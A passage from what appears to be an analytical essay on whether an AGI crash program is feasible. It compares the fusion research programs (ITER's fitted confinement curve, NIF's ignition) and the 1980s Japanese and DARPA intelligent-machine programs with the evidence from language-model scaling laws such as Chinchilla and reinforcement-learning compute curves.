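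In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out when a plasma would produce more energy than it loses. This depends on the density of nuclei (*n*), the temperature (*T*), and the energy confinement time (*τ*), which is the energy stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat leaks out.

Each deuterium-tritium reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and an alpha particle, which stays in the plasma and heats it. A plasma keeps itself hot if this heating at least matches the leak:

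(*n*²/4) × ⟨*σv*⟩ × *E*α ≥ 3*nT*/*τ*

Here ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature, and *E*α is the energy of an alpha particle. In the temperature range that matters most, ⟨*σv*⟩ rises roughly with the square of the temperature. The condition then becomes a single product:

*n* × *T* × *τ* ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Physicists measure plasma temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each about 11.6 million degrees. A plasma at 15 keV with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter must hold its heat for two seconds. Air has roughly 250,000 times as many molecules per cubic meter.

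There are two main ways to reach the required product. A tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets, holds a thin plasma for seconds or longer. Lasers can instead crush a tiny fuel pellet until it is so dense that it burns in about a ten-billionth of a second, before it can fly apart.

When a plasma is not self-sustaining, engineers measure success by the gain, *Q*, which is fusion power divided by the heating power delivered to the plasma. A power station needs a *Q* well above 1. If the plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heaters turn half of their electricity into heat in the plasma, it needs a *Q* of about 5 just to run its heaters.

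### A power plant by 2000

In 1976 the US energy research agency published a plan for fusion electricity. Under the plan, a demonstration plant could supply the grid by 2000 if the government built a series of test machines on time. The plan also included slower schedules with less funding, and the slowest had no date for a plant.

Congress adopted the ambitious date in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century (U.S. Code, 2010). When President Jimmy Carter signed it, he said there was "considerable confidence" that people could achieve a controlled fusion reaction (*Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, 1980). Physics Today reported that November that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version, which required the test machine by 1987, as unrealistically ambitious.

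*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* describes the act as a $20 billion, 20-year effort, but Congress never provided money on that scale. GAO (1983), the congressional audit office, reported that by April 1983 the Department of Energy had not submitted the management plan the law required, and that the department blamed funding constraints and uncertainties. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1993, Senator Bennett Johnston said the country had spent almost $10 billion on magnetic fusion in four decades. That is about half of what the act's supporters had wanted to spend over 20 years.

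Laboratory fusion power still rose 100 million-fold over 20 years and passed 10 megawatts (MW) by the mid-1990s, according to Nuclear News (2002). In 1997 JET, a European tokamak in England, produced 16 MW of fusion power from about 24 MW of heating, a ratio (*Q*) of roughly 0.67. By then Congress was cutting the budget, and the largest US tokamak closed.

Supporters of fusion often blame the missed date on a lack of money, and they have a case, since most of the test machines in the 1976 plan were never built. But after 1976 physicists also found that plasma held its heat less well than they had expected, a problem that more money could not have prevented. In early tokamaks an electric current heated the plasma, and measurements suggested that a bigger, denser machine would hold its heat well. When researchers added stronger heating with beams of fast atoms, the plasma lost heat faster as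 they raised the power. Then in 1982 the German physicist Fritz Wagner and colleagues found that above a certain heating power, the plasma in their tokamak suddenly switched to a state in which it held its heat about twice as long. Nobody had predicted this high-confinement mode, and reactor designers have relied on it ever since.

### Sizing ITER with a fitted curve

ITER is a large tokamak under construction in southern France, paid for by the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, India and South Korea. It is supposed to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a *Q* of 10. To design it, engineers had to know how big the machine had to be to hold its heat long enough.

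Turbulence carries most of the heat out of a tokamak, in eddies of many sizes that interact with one another. These interactions are hard to calculate, and in the 1990s physicists could not solve the basic equations that govern a plasma for a whole reactor, although they knew what the equations were. Simulations have improved a great deal since then, but the plasma's thin outer layer, which largely determines performance in the high-confinement mode, remains difficult to predict.

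The designers turned to measurements instead. They gathered data from about a dozen smaller tokamaks and fitted a power law, the same mathematical form as many of AI's scaling laws:

*τ* = 0.0562 × *I*^0.93 × *B*^0.15 × *n*^0.41 × *P*^−0.69 × *R*^1.97 × *κ*^0.78 × *ε*^0.58 × *M*^0.19

*I* is the current in the plasma, *B* the magnetic field, *n* the density in units of 10¹⁹ per cubic meter, *P* the heating power and *R* the radius of the ring. The last three terms describe how tall the plasma's cross-section is for its width, how fat the ring is, and how heavy the fuel is. The formula predicts that, with everything else fixed, doubling the radius makes confinement almost four times as long, while doubling the heating power cuts it by 38%. For ITER it predicts between 3.5 and 4 seconds, compared with about one second in JET.

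The partners also used the formula to negotiate the machine's size. A 1998 design had a radius of about 8 meters and was meant to sustain its burn without external heating. Governments balked at the price, and the United States withdrew for some years. Engineers then used the formula to design a cheaper machine, with a radius of 6.2 meters and the more modest goal of *Q* = 10.

Small errors in such a formula can have large effects. At *Q* = 10, alpha particles would supply about 100 MW of ITER's heating and external heaters the other 50 MW. If the confinement time were a fifth shorter than predicted, keeping the same plasma hot would take 187.5 MW. The heaters would have to provide 87.5 MW of that, and *Q* would drop below 6. If the confinement time were a fifth longer, the heaters would need to supply only 25 MW and *Q* would be 20.

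An error of a fifth is quite possible. ITER's radius is about 2.1 times JET's, so if the true exponent on *R* were 1.7 instead of 1.97, ITER's confinement time would be 18% shorter, other things being equal. In 2021 Geert Verdoolaege and colleagues refitted the power law with newer data, including results from machines with metal walls like ITER's. In their preferred fit, confinement time depended much less on size, and the predicted time for ITER was somewhat shorter.

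ITER will also operate in a condition that none of the machines behind the formula reached. In JET's best experiments, external heaters supplied most of the heat. In ITER at full performance, two-thirds would come from the plasma's own alpha particles, which could change the turbulence for better or worse. The formula has no term for this, and it applies only if the plasma enters the high-confinement mode. Earlier fits failed when physicists extrapolated them to strong heating, a condition they had not yet measured.

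The curve was still a sensible basis for building ITER. It combined decades of measurements on machines of very different sizes, and ITER's radius was only about twice JET's. No theory at the time could have provided a better basis. The curve justified one larger experiment, which is how Johnston described ITER when he told the Senate that its purpose was to find out whether anyone could build a demonstration reactor.

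Even a perfect confinement formula would leave out much of what a power plant needs, because measurements of how heat leaks from a plasma don't cover wall damage or fuel production. The plant's walls must survive years of neutron bombardment. The plant must also make its own tritium, which barely exists in nature, by absorbing neutrons in lithium. No fusion machine has yet run a complete system for making tritium.

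### ITER's schedule and costs

ITER's partners signed their agreement in 2006. The dates and approximate construction costs have changed several times since then:

| Plan from | Start of operation | Deuterium-tritium fuel | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | early 2020s | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €25 billion |

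The totals are rough because the partners mostly contribute finished components instead of cash, and each counts its costs differently. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the full cost at $65 billion, a figure that ITER's managers disputed. Moving the start date from 2025 to 2034 also makes the latest delay look longer than it is. Under the 2016 plan, ITER would have started with a brief, low-power test of an incomplete machine, while under the 2024 plan it will start research with most of its equipment in place. The planned date for running ITER on real fusion fuel was pushed back four years.

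Little of this delay came from gaps in plasma physics. In 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of some huge sections of its steel vacuum vessel did not match well enough to weld, and that cooling pipes had cracked from corrosion. The French nuclear regulator had also halted part of the assembly. The project divided manufacturing among seven partners so that each would gain experience, which made it harder to get parts to fit together. These are failures of engineering and management, like the fire that delayed Apollo, so ITER's record is weaker evidence about unsolved science than its critics sometimes suggest. The missing science does affect the project's scale, because the partners need a machine this large to find out how a burning plasma behaves.

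### Ignition by laser

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California ran the first controlled fusion experiment to produce more energy than reached the target. It fired 192 laser beams at a small cylinder that held a fuel pellet. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) and the fusion reactions released 3.15 MJ, a gain of about 1.5.

The lasers had drawn about 300 MJ from the grid to do this, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. In April 2025 NIF released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, more than four times the energy delivered but less than 3% of what the lasers consumed. NIF's main purpose is to help the government maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions, and its lasers were not designed to be efficient. A power plant would need much better lasers that fire several times a second, as well as cheap pellets.

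NIF opened in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion, and it also had a deadline, since its managers planned to reach ignition by the fall of 2012. Computer simulations predicted that they would. Real pellets produced far less energy than predicted, partly because they collapsed unevenly and shell material mixed into the fuel. Over the next ten years the scientists changed the shape of the laser pulse, replaced plastic shells with diamond ones and made the targets more precisely. In August 2021 one shot released 1.35 MJ, but the first attempts to repeat it produced at most about half of that, because flaws too small to control had a large effect near the ignition threshold.

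NIF missed its 2012 deadline for ignition even though it had the money, the lasers and detailed simulations. Its scientists eventually achieved ignition, ten years late, because they could fire the lasers again, measure what had gone wrong and change the next target, as Rocketdyne had done with the F-1 injector.

Private companies have since begun working on fusion, and by mid-2025 investors had put nearly $10 billion into them, by the industry association's count. One of the largest, Commonwealth Fusion Systems near Boston, was building a tokamak called SPARC and aimed to show net energy from its plasma in 2027. New superconductors allow SPARC's magnets to reach more than twice ITER's field strength, so its radius can be less than a third of ITER's. Its designers predicted a *Q* of about 11, largely with the same confinement formula, so SPARC may test that formula long before ITER does.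 No fusion machine built by 2025 had produced net electricity.

### Why the bomb and Apollo were different

The cancer and fusion programs differed from the bomb and Apollo more clearly in how long it took to find out that an attempt had failed than in how hard the science was. Emilio Segrè's group needed a few milligrams of reactor plutonium and some months to show that the plutonium gun would not work. The F-1's engineers could set off a small bomb in a running engine and see within milliseconds whether it recovered. Cancer researchers often had to follow patients for five years before they could call a treatment a cure. In magnetic fusion, the next informative experiment can take a generation to build.

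Groves could pay for three ways of enriching uranium because physicists could describe all three. NCI's planners could fund many laboratories, but they didn't know enough to list genes that healthy cells already carry among the approaches to try, and they spent heavily on the best hypothesis they had. In the terms used earlier, cancer had plenty of surface area for clinical trials and virus hunting, but almost none for discovering the role of those genes, which mattered most.

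Even a working fusion reactor would have to compete on price, like the other energy technologies Congress funded after the 1973 oil embargo. Its competitors include gas, solar and wind power, which have all become cheaper since 1980.

Neither cancer nor fusion research was funded on Apollo's scale, so an advocate of crash programs could argue that neither is a fair test. In 1976 NCI's budget was about 0.04% of US GDP, a tenth of the share that the bomb and Apollo each took at their peaks, and magnetic fusion never received even that share. For cancer, Marston's answer still seems right: ten times the budget would have gone to ideas that later turned out to be wrong if spent in 1961, and mostly to the search for cancer viruses if spent in 1971.

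The objection is stronger for fusion. In 1980, physicists could specify the next machine and name several rival designs. Money on Apollo's scale might have built some of them side by side and produced a burning plasma decades ago, though it could not have guaranteed an affordable power plant. Instead, the US magnetic program had narrowed to a single approach, ITER, as Johnston told the Senate in 1993. Every delay in building ITER has also delayed finding out whether that approach works.

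## Earlier state programs to build intelligent machines

In the 1980s, Japan and the United States each ran a ten-year state program to build intelligent machines. These programs are closer precedents for an AGI project than cancer or fusion research because they had much the same goal. Engineers in both programs built the fast parallel computers they had planned, but the computers were not intelligent.

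### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The four earlier generations of hardware had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The planners wanted computers that could converse in ordinary language, translate, interpret pictures and give expert advice. MITI set up a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, and staffed it largely with young engineers on loan from Japan's computer companies. Over ten years the project cost a little more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

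ICOT committed to logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer answers questions by deduction. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, the computer looks up her children and then their children. ICOT aimed for 100 million to 1 billion steps of deduction, called inferences, per second, when existing machines managed between 10,000 and 100,000.

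The speed was to come from parallel hardware, since many processors can test different rules at once. But when one rule leads to a dead end, an ordinary logic program goes back and tries another, and this search is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors. ICOT's parallel language, KL1, therefore left out automatic search. When several rules fit, a KL1 program commits to one and discards the others. This made parallel programs practical, but programmers had to write the search procedures that logic programming had supplied automatically.

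By 1992 ICOT's largest machine had 512 processors and had roughly reached the bottom of the target range for speed. Researchers used the machines to compare protein sequences, design circuits and model legal reasoning, and one of their theorem provers settled some open problems in algebra. ICOT did not build the conversational, knowledgeable computer that MITI had wanted. The ministry gave the software away.

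The hardware did not sell either. From the mid-1980s ordinary microprocessors became about 50% faster every year, and mass-market sales paid for their development. At that rate, a specialized machine that starts out ten times faster loses its lead in less than six years. Ordinary workstations also ran logic programs well enough that few customers wanted a computer built around one unusual language. American companies that made special computers for Lisp, the main language of AI research at the time, lost their market in the same way.

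In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American program of that name, Roland and Shiman (2002) conclude that Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project strengthened the country's computing infrastructure, but that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the same period.

### DARPA's pyramid

In 1983 many in Congress feared that Japan was about to overtake the United States in computing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used that fear to win money for a program called the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA had spent $1.0 billion on it by 1993, or roughly $100 million a year.

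Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the program as a pyramid. Shared infrastructure, such as networks and a chip-making service, formed the base. Better chips came next, then parallel computers, and then four kinds of AI software: vision, speech recognition, natural language and expert systems. An expert system applies if-then rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. Near the top were three military applications:

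- The Autonomous Land Vehicle would scout 50 kilometers across country without a driver, at up to 60 km/h.
- The Pilot's Associate would help a fighter pilot monitor the aircraft, assess threats and revise plans.
- Battle management systems would help naval commanders predict events and plan operations.

Kahn thought that researchers should strengthen the lower layers and see what became possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on named products and dated milestones because he had to sell the program to Congress. Roland and Shiman compare this choice with one President Kennedy faced in 1961, and they liken Cooper's approach to Apollo. Kennedy's science adviser had suggested a program to desalinate seawater, but Kennedy chose the moon, which had more political appeal.

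In the resulting plan, DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 rules per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The vehicle's vision system would need hardware that could run 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second and fit into 15 cubic feet (0.4 cubic meters) at most. Computers of the day ran 30 million to 40 million instructions per second.

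Some of the dates had a weaker basis. Clint Kelly, who managed the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule was reasonable. He found their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected, and he settled for a schedule they still considered too hard.

### Which parts worked

The results varied widely from one part of the pyramid to another:

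| Part | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel computers | 1,000 processors working together by 1987 | Machines with up to 64,000 simple processors; speed records in 1991 |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words in an office, 500 in a noisy cockpit | Office goal met; noise and stress still a problem in 1990 |
| Vision | Guiding a vehicle across open country | Road following, easily upset by changes in light |
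| Expert systems | A general-purpose tool running 30,000 rules | No such tool; useful systems built one at a time |
| Land vehicle | Scouting missions without a driver | Canceled |
| Pilot's Associate | A working assistant in the cockpit | Canceled after producing some useful components |
| Battle management | Planning tools for naval commanders | Two systems in regular use by the late 1980s |

The program's most celebrated product was DART, a later addition that helped the military plan transport. In 1990 planners used it to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, reportedly said that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI within a few months. *ARPA and SCI* (2018), an essay reviewing Roland and Shiman's book, points out that such a quick payback could just as well show how expensive wars are.

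DARPA also left researchers with better tools. Its chip-making service, MOSIS, which predated the initiative, combined many designs into one production run. A student could submit a design by email and have a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. Several designers of parallel computers relied on it. Carnegie Mellon University's experimental vans were forerunners of the cars that entered DARPA's driverless races in the 2000s, which helped start today's self-driving industry. In Japan, ICOT trained a generation of engineers in parallel computing and AI. As with the war on cancer, the lasting benefits were mainly skills and methods that researchers later used for other purposes.

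### Why the layers did not connect

DARPA started work on every layer at once, so the engineers working on the top layer had to design products around technology that did not exist yet. For example, the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the land vehicle in August 1984, but most of the researchers who were supposed to supply its vision software signed their contracts between January 1985 and 1986. DARPA had scheduled the first demonstration for May 1985, so the company bought most of the parts off the shelf.

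The vehicle passed that test by following about a kilometer of road at walking pace. But it had trouble with shadows, patches of new asphalt and, in the fall, low sunlight reflecting off pebbles in the road surface. One road-finding program assumed that the ground was flat, another handled hills better but failed on curves, and a third could handle both but ran too slowly on the onboard computers. The engineers were so busy preparing demonstrations that outside researchers could hardly use the vehicle for experiments, and Carnegie Mellon built its own van, Navlab, instead.

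Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted. Directors changed repeatedly, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted the work. They conclude that the program "failed for want of connection", but also that no plan could have connected its components in advance, because they still had to be invented.

*ARPA and SCI* puts much less of the blame on management. Chips and parallel computers, the lower layers of the program's pyramid, improved enormously, but the expert systems above them could not use the extra speed. This is strong evidence that better coordination would not have saved the program.

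Faster computers could apply an expert system's rules more quickly, but people still had to write the rules and make them consistent. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, took 20 person-years to produce. At that rate, the 30,000 rules DARPA wanted would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. Rules can also conflict or combine in unexpected ways, and the number of possible pairs rises from about 113,000 with 475 rules to about 450 million with 30,000.

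DARPA wanted a tool for building expert systems on any subject, and it hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop one. Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the effort was misguided. He argued that existing expert systems owed their success to clever programming for narrow tasks, not to general principles of intelligence. He declined to extend the two companies' funding, and neither delivered the tool. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's work, wrote in 1993 that the technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

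### The false roadmap

Levin and Maas mention Strategic Computing in a footnote as a case in which DARPA wrongly judged that it was on the runway, the period when a crash program can finish the job. The case casts some doubt on their own list of signals for recognizing that period, because DARPA had a roadmap of sub-problems, separate teams working in parallel, and rivals who seemed to agree that the time was right. The agreement among governments was weak evidence, though, because Britain started its Alvey program in response to Japan's, as DARPA had started Strategic Computing.

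Both roadmaps were reasonable plans for building a particular kind of machine. ICOT could list what a parallel inference computer required, and DARPA could do the same for a large expert system. But neither list included a workable way for a machine to acquire the everyday knowledge and perceptual skill that people cannot write down as rules, so engineers could complete every item and still not have an intelligent machine. DARPA's planners had conceded in an earlier draft of their plan that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs".

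DARPA had a sounder roadmap for speech recognition. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that DARPA chose many of its benchmarks, including the speech vocabularies, to suit the three applications, so the speech targets measured something a user wanted. DARPA later gave all the teams the same recorded samples every year and compared their results. The teams used statistical models that estimated from recordings which sounds and words were likely to follow one another, so they could improve the models with more recordings and see the error rate fall.

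The main targets for expert systems were the number of rules and the speed of applying them. A team could reach both without learning whether its system had become more competent. A list of sub-problems is therefore better evidence when researchers have already seen that progress on them improves performance on the goal. Neither program had such evidence for general intelligence.

### Was the problem only the wrong bet?

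Supporters of an AGI project can reasonably reply that both programs backed hand-written rules and logic and used computers far too weak for the job. Today's developers instead train neural networks on data. These networks already recognize speech, interpret images and steer driverless taxis, which covers much of what DARPA wanted in 1983.

The budgets were small as well, as they were for cancer and fusion. Strategic Computing cost about 0.002% of US GDP a year, roughly 1/200 of Apollo's peak share. But a larger budget probably wouldn't have changed much, since both programs came closest to meeting their hardware goals, and more money for expert systems would mostly have gone to paying more people to write rules.

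The reply holds only if a shortage of computing power was the real obstacle in the 1980s, which is partly true. Faster onboard computers would have let the land vehicle run its best road-finding program. *ARPA and SCI* cites the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says his approach did not work at the time because computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. But he adds that researchers had some details of the networks wrong, such as how to set their starting values. Researchers would still have had to find those corrections even with the right approach and enough computing power.

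The planners could also have known about the approach that eventually prevailed. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained a small neural network to steer Navlab, a vehicle DARPA had paid for, using examples instead of hand-written rules for recognizing a road. The 1983 pyramid did not include this approach. A program with more money would probably have spent most of it on the approach that leading experts favored, as the National Cancer Institute did with viruses.

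The case for an AGI project also assumes that today's approach isn't missing a necessary idea. Its success so far doesn't settle this, because expert systems had successes too. MYCIN performed well on its narrow medical task, and the computer maker DEC used an expert system to configure customers' orders. DARPA based its optimism in 1983 on results like these. Supporters of an AGI project have much better evidence, since one kind of model now handles a huge range of tasks and developers have measured how it improves with more computing power. But they need to show that this improvement will continue all the way to AGI, and that a government can buy what AI still lacks.

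## Whether scaling laws have made frontier AI an engineering problem

DARPA's planners had no way to estimate how much more competent another thousand rules would make an expert system. AI developers can now make roughly this kind of estimate with scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls them "one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning". They are the best evidence for premise 3, that AGI mainly requires scaling up science that researchers already understand. They also supply the production function that Levin and Maas listed among the signals of a runway.

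### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay, is the best-known statement of the outlook behind scaling. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In 1997 a program defeated the world chess champion by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go about 20 years later. In a DARPA speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

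Sutton saw the same sequence each time. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a rival approach based on search or learning overtakes it. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had favored the human-centered approach that lost.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is weaker support for a crash program than it seems. If compute drives progress, a government can speed up progress by buying more compute. But Sutton attributes progress to the long fall in the price of computing, and extra computing helps only when someone has a method that can use it. Japan's ICOT and DARPA both bought very fast parallel machines in the 1980s, and their expert systems gained little from the speed. Researchers had to invent the search and learning methods that Sutton praises, and he doesn't claim that they have finished.

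### The first laws for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be zero if the model always gave that token a probability of 100%, but no model can do that with real text because several continuations are usually possible.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power of model size, data or compute when the other two were not in short supply. With the best use of compute (*C*), loss was proportional to *C*^−0.05 over eight orders of magnitude, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%, whether the model was small or large.

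The design of the network mattered much less. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss. An organization that wanted a better model apparently needed more hardware, and didn't have to wait for a cleverer design.

The paper also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several laboratories followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

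Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that the advice was wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of its parameters and more than four times its data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and also beat a model with 530 billion parameters.

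Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the earlier error to the training schedule. Developers make progressively smaller adjustments to a model during training, and how quickly the adjustments should shrink depends on how much text is left. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, which overstated the loss of models trained on less text. Most of their models were also small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

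### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with a perfect model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third for limited training data. Their fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

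Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so Chinchilla needed about 6 × 10²³. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger would take 100 times as much. The formula gives these results:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
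| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher's main problem was too little training text, which an even larger model could not have fixed. The last row shows how quickly returns diminish. A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12, which raises the probability of the correct token from about 14% to 16% on a typical prediction. The formula doesn't predict what a model can do at either loss, so it cannot show whether the improvement is worth the money.

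The constants turned out to be wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colors and positions of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

With these constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, and the model with ten times the parameters and data reaches 1.89. The predicted benefit of 100 times the compute shrinks from 0.12 to 0.09, and the larger model's loss is only 0.07 above the floor.

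Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The original paper had rounded the exponents too much, and its fitting software had stopped before finding the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed the software problem. The paper's error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The main advice survived the correction. The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla and with their other two methods. The original constants had implied about 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this 20-token ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies often train a smaller model for much longer because it will be cheaper to run.

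### Forecasting a model before training it

OpenAI put the method to a harder test with GPT-4. Training a model of that size is too expensive to repeat, so developers cannot tune it by trial and error. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve relating loss *L* to compute *C*, of the form *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code shortly after the main run began, without using any of its results. The prediction closely matched the actual loss.

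OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI correctly extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in compute. Engineers on past crash programs had nothing comparable. NASA's engineers could not predict from a small injector whether a large one would burn steadily, and ITER's designers relied on a fitted curve to extrapolate to a machine only about twice the radius of the largest they had measured.

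Scaling laws provide the strongest case for premise 3. They let developers test a recipe cheaply and forecast what the full-scale run will produce before paying for it. Most of the remaining work is building data centers, which contractors can break into parts and price. The trend might not continue all the way to AGI, but a sponsor can check whether it still holds before committing to each much larger cluster.

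Evidence from late 2026 supports this case. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) fits curves to a model's whole training run, whereas older laws covered only the end. The curves describe evaluation scores as well as loss, and they hold for different network designs and for models that handle images as well as text.

OpenAI also published measurements of how well its models predict code they have not seen before, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a further internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pre-training is still producing gains. However, OpenAI plotted the results by date, not by compute, so the chart doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more chips, better data or better methods. The chart is good evidence that progress continues, but weaker evidence that money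 alone would have produced it.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Pre-training is no longer the only stage that uses a lot of compute. Models learn much of their skill at reasoning and acting as agents through reinforcement learning, and developers have less experience forecasting its results than those of pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues wrote in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025) that the method for scaling reinforcement learning "remains more art than science", and they used more than 400,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time trying to change that.

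Their models practiced on math problems, and the researchers measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 similar problems they had held back. This pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / [1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*k*]

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *k* = 2, close to the value in one of the paper's fits, a model makes 80% of its possible gain at twice *C*mid and 94% at four times *C*mid, so compute beyond that adds very little.

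"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and tried it on a model with 8 billion parameters. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the pass rate at 100,000, and a forecast for a larger model was also successful. These results are useful, but they extrapolate by a factor of two or three, compared with the factor of 10,000 that separated GPT-4 from its test models.

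The ceiling matters more for premise 3. Different recipes level off at different pass rates, and no amount of compute takes a recipe above its own ceiling. In one early version, doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A sponsor who bought ten times as many chips for the less precise version would still have ended up near 52%. Larger models, bigger batches of problems and longer answers also raised the ceiling, while several techniques that people had expected to raise it only made training faster.

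Some methods that led with small amounts of compute fell behind with large amounts, so a brief trial could pick the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues argue that researchers can avoid this by fitting a full curve to early results from each run and comparing the projected ceilings. The later *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) covers how to divide the compute for generating practice answers. The curves so far describe one model with a fixed set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work laws that also cover model size, pre-training compute and the amount of practice data.

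Compute can also be used to give a model more time to think. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so users can pay for more computation on a hard question. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although these models cost considerably more to run. In the ScaleRL experiments, raising the limit on an answer's length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling on performance.

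These methods give a government more ways to improve performance by spending money. But Hoffmann and colleagues' formula contains only model size and training data, so nobody could have used it in 2022 to predict how much thinking time would improve performance. Researchers had to discover that a model could learn to use that time well.

### When new text runs out

The 2022 formula assumes that a model sees each piece of text roughly once. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on nearly 300 trillion tokens. A project with more funding can buy more chips, but it can't easily increase the amount of text people write.

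If a developer has only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and keeps making the model larger, the formula's size penalty shrinks toward zero but its data penalty does not change. Under the formula, the loss therefore cannot fall below 1.85 with the original constants or 1.89 with the corrected ones. Repeating the text helps for a while, but the model eventually begins to memorize it.

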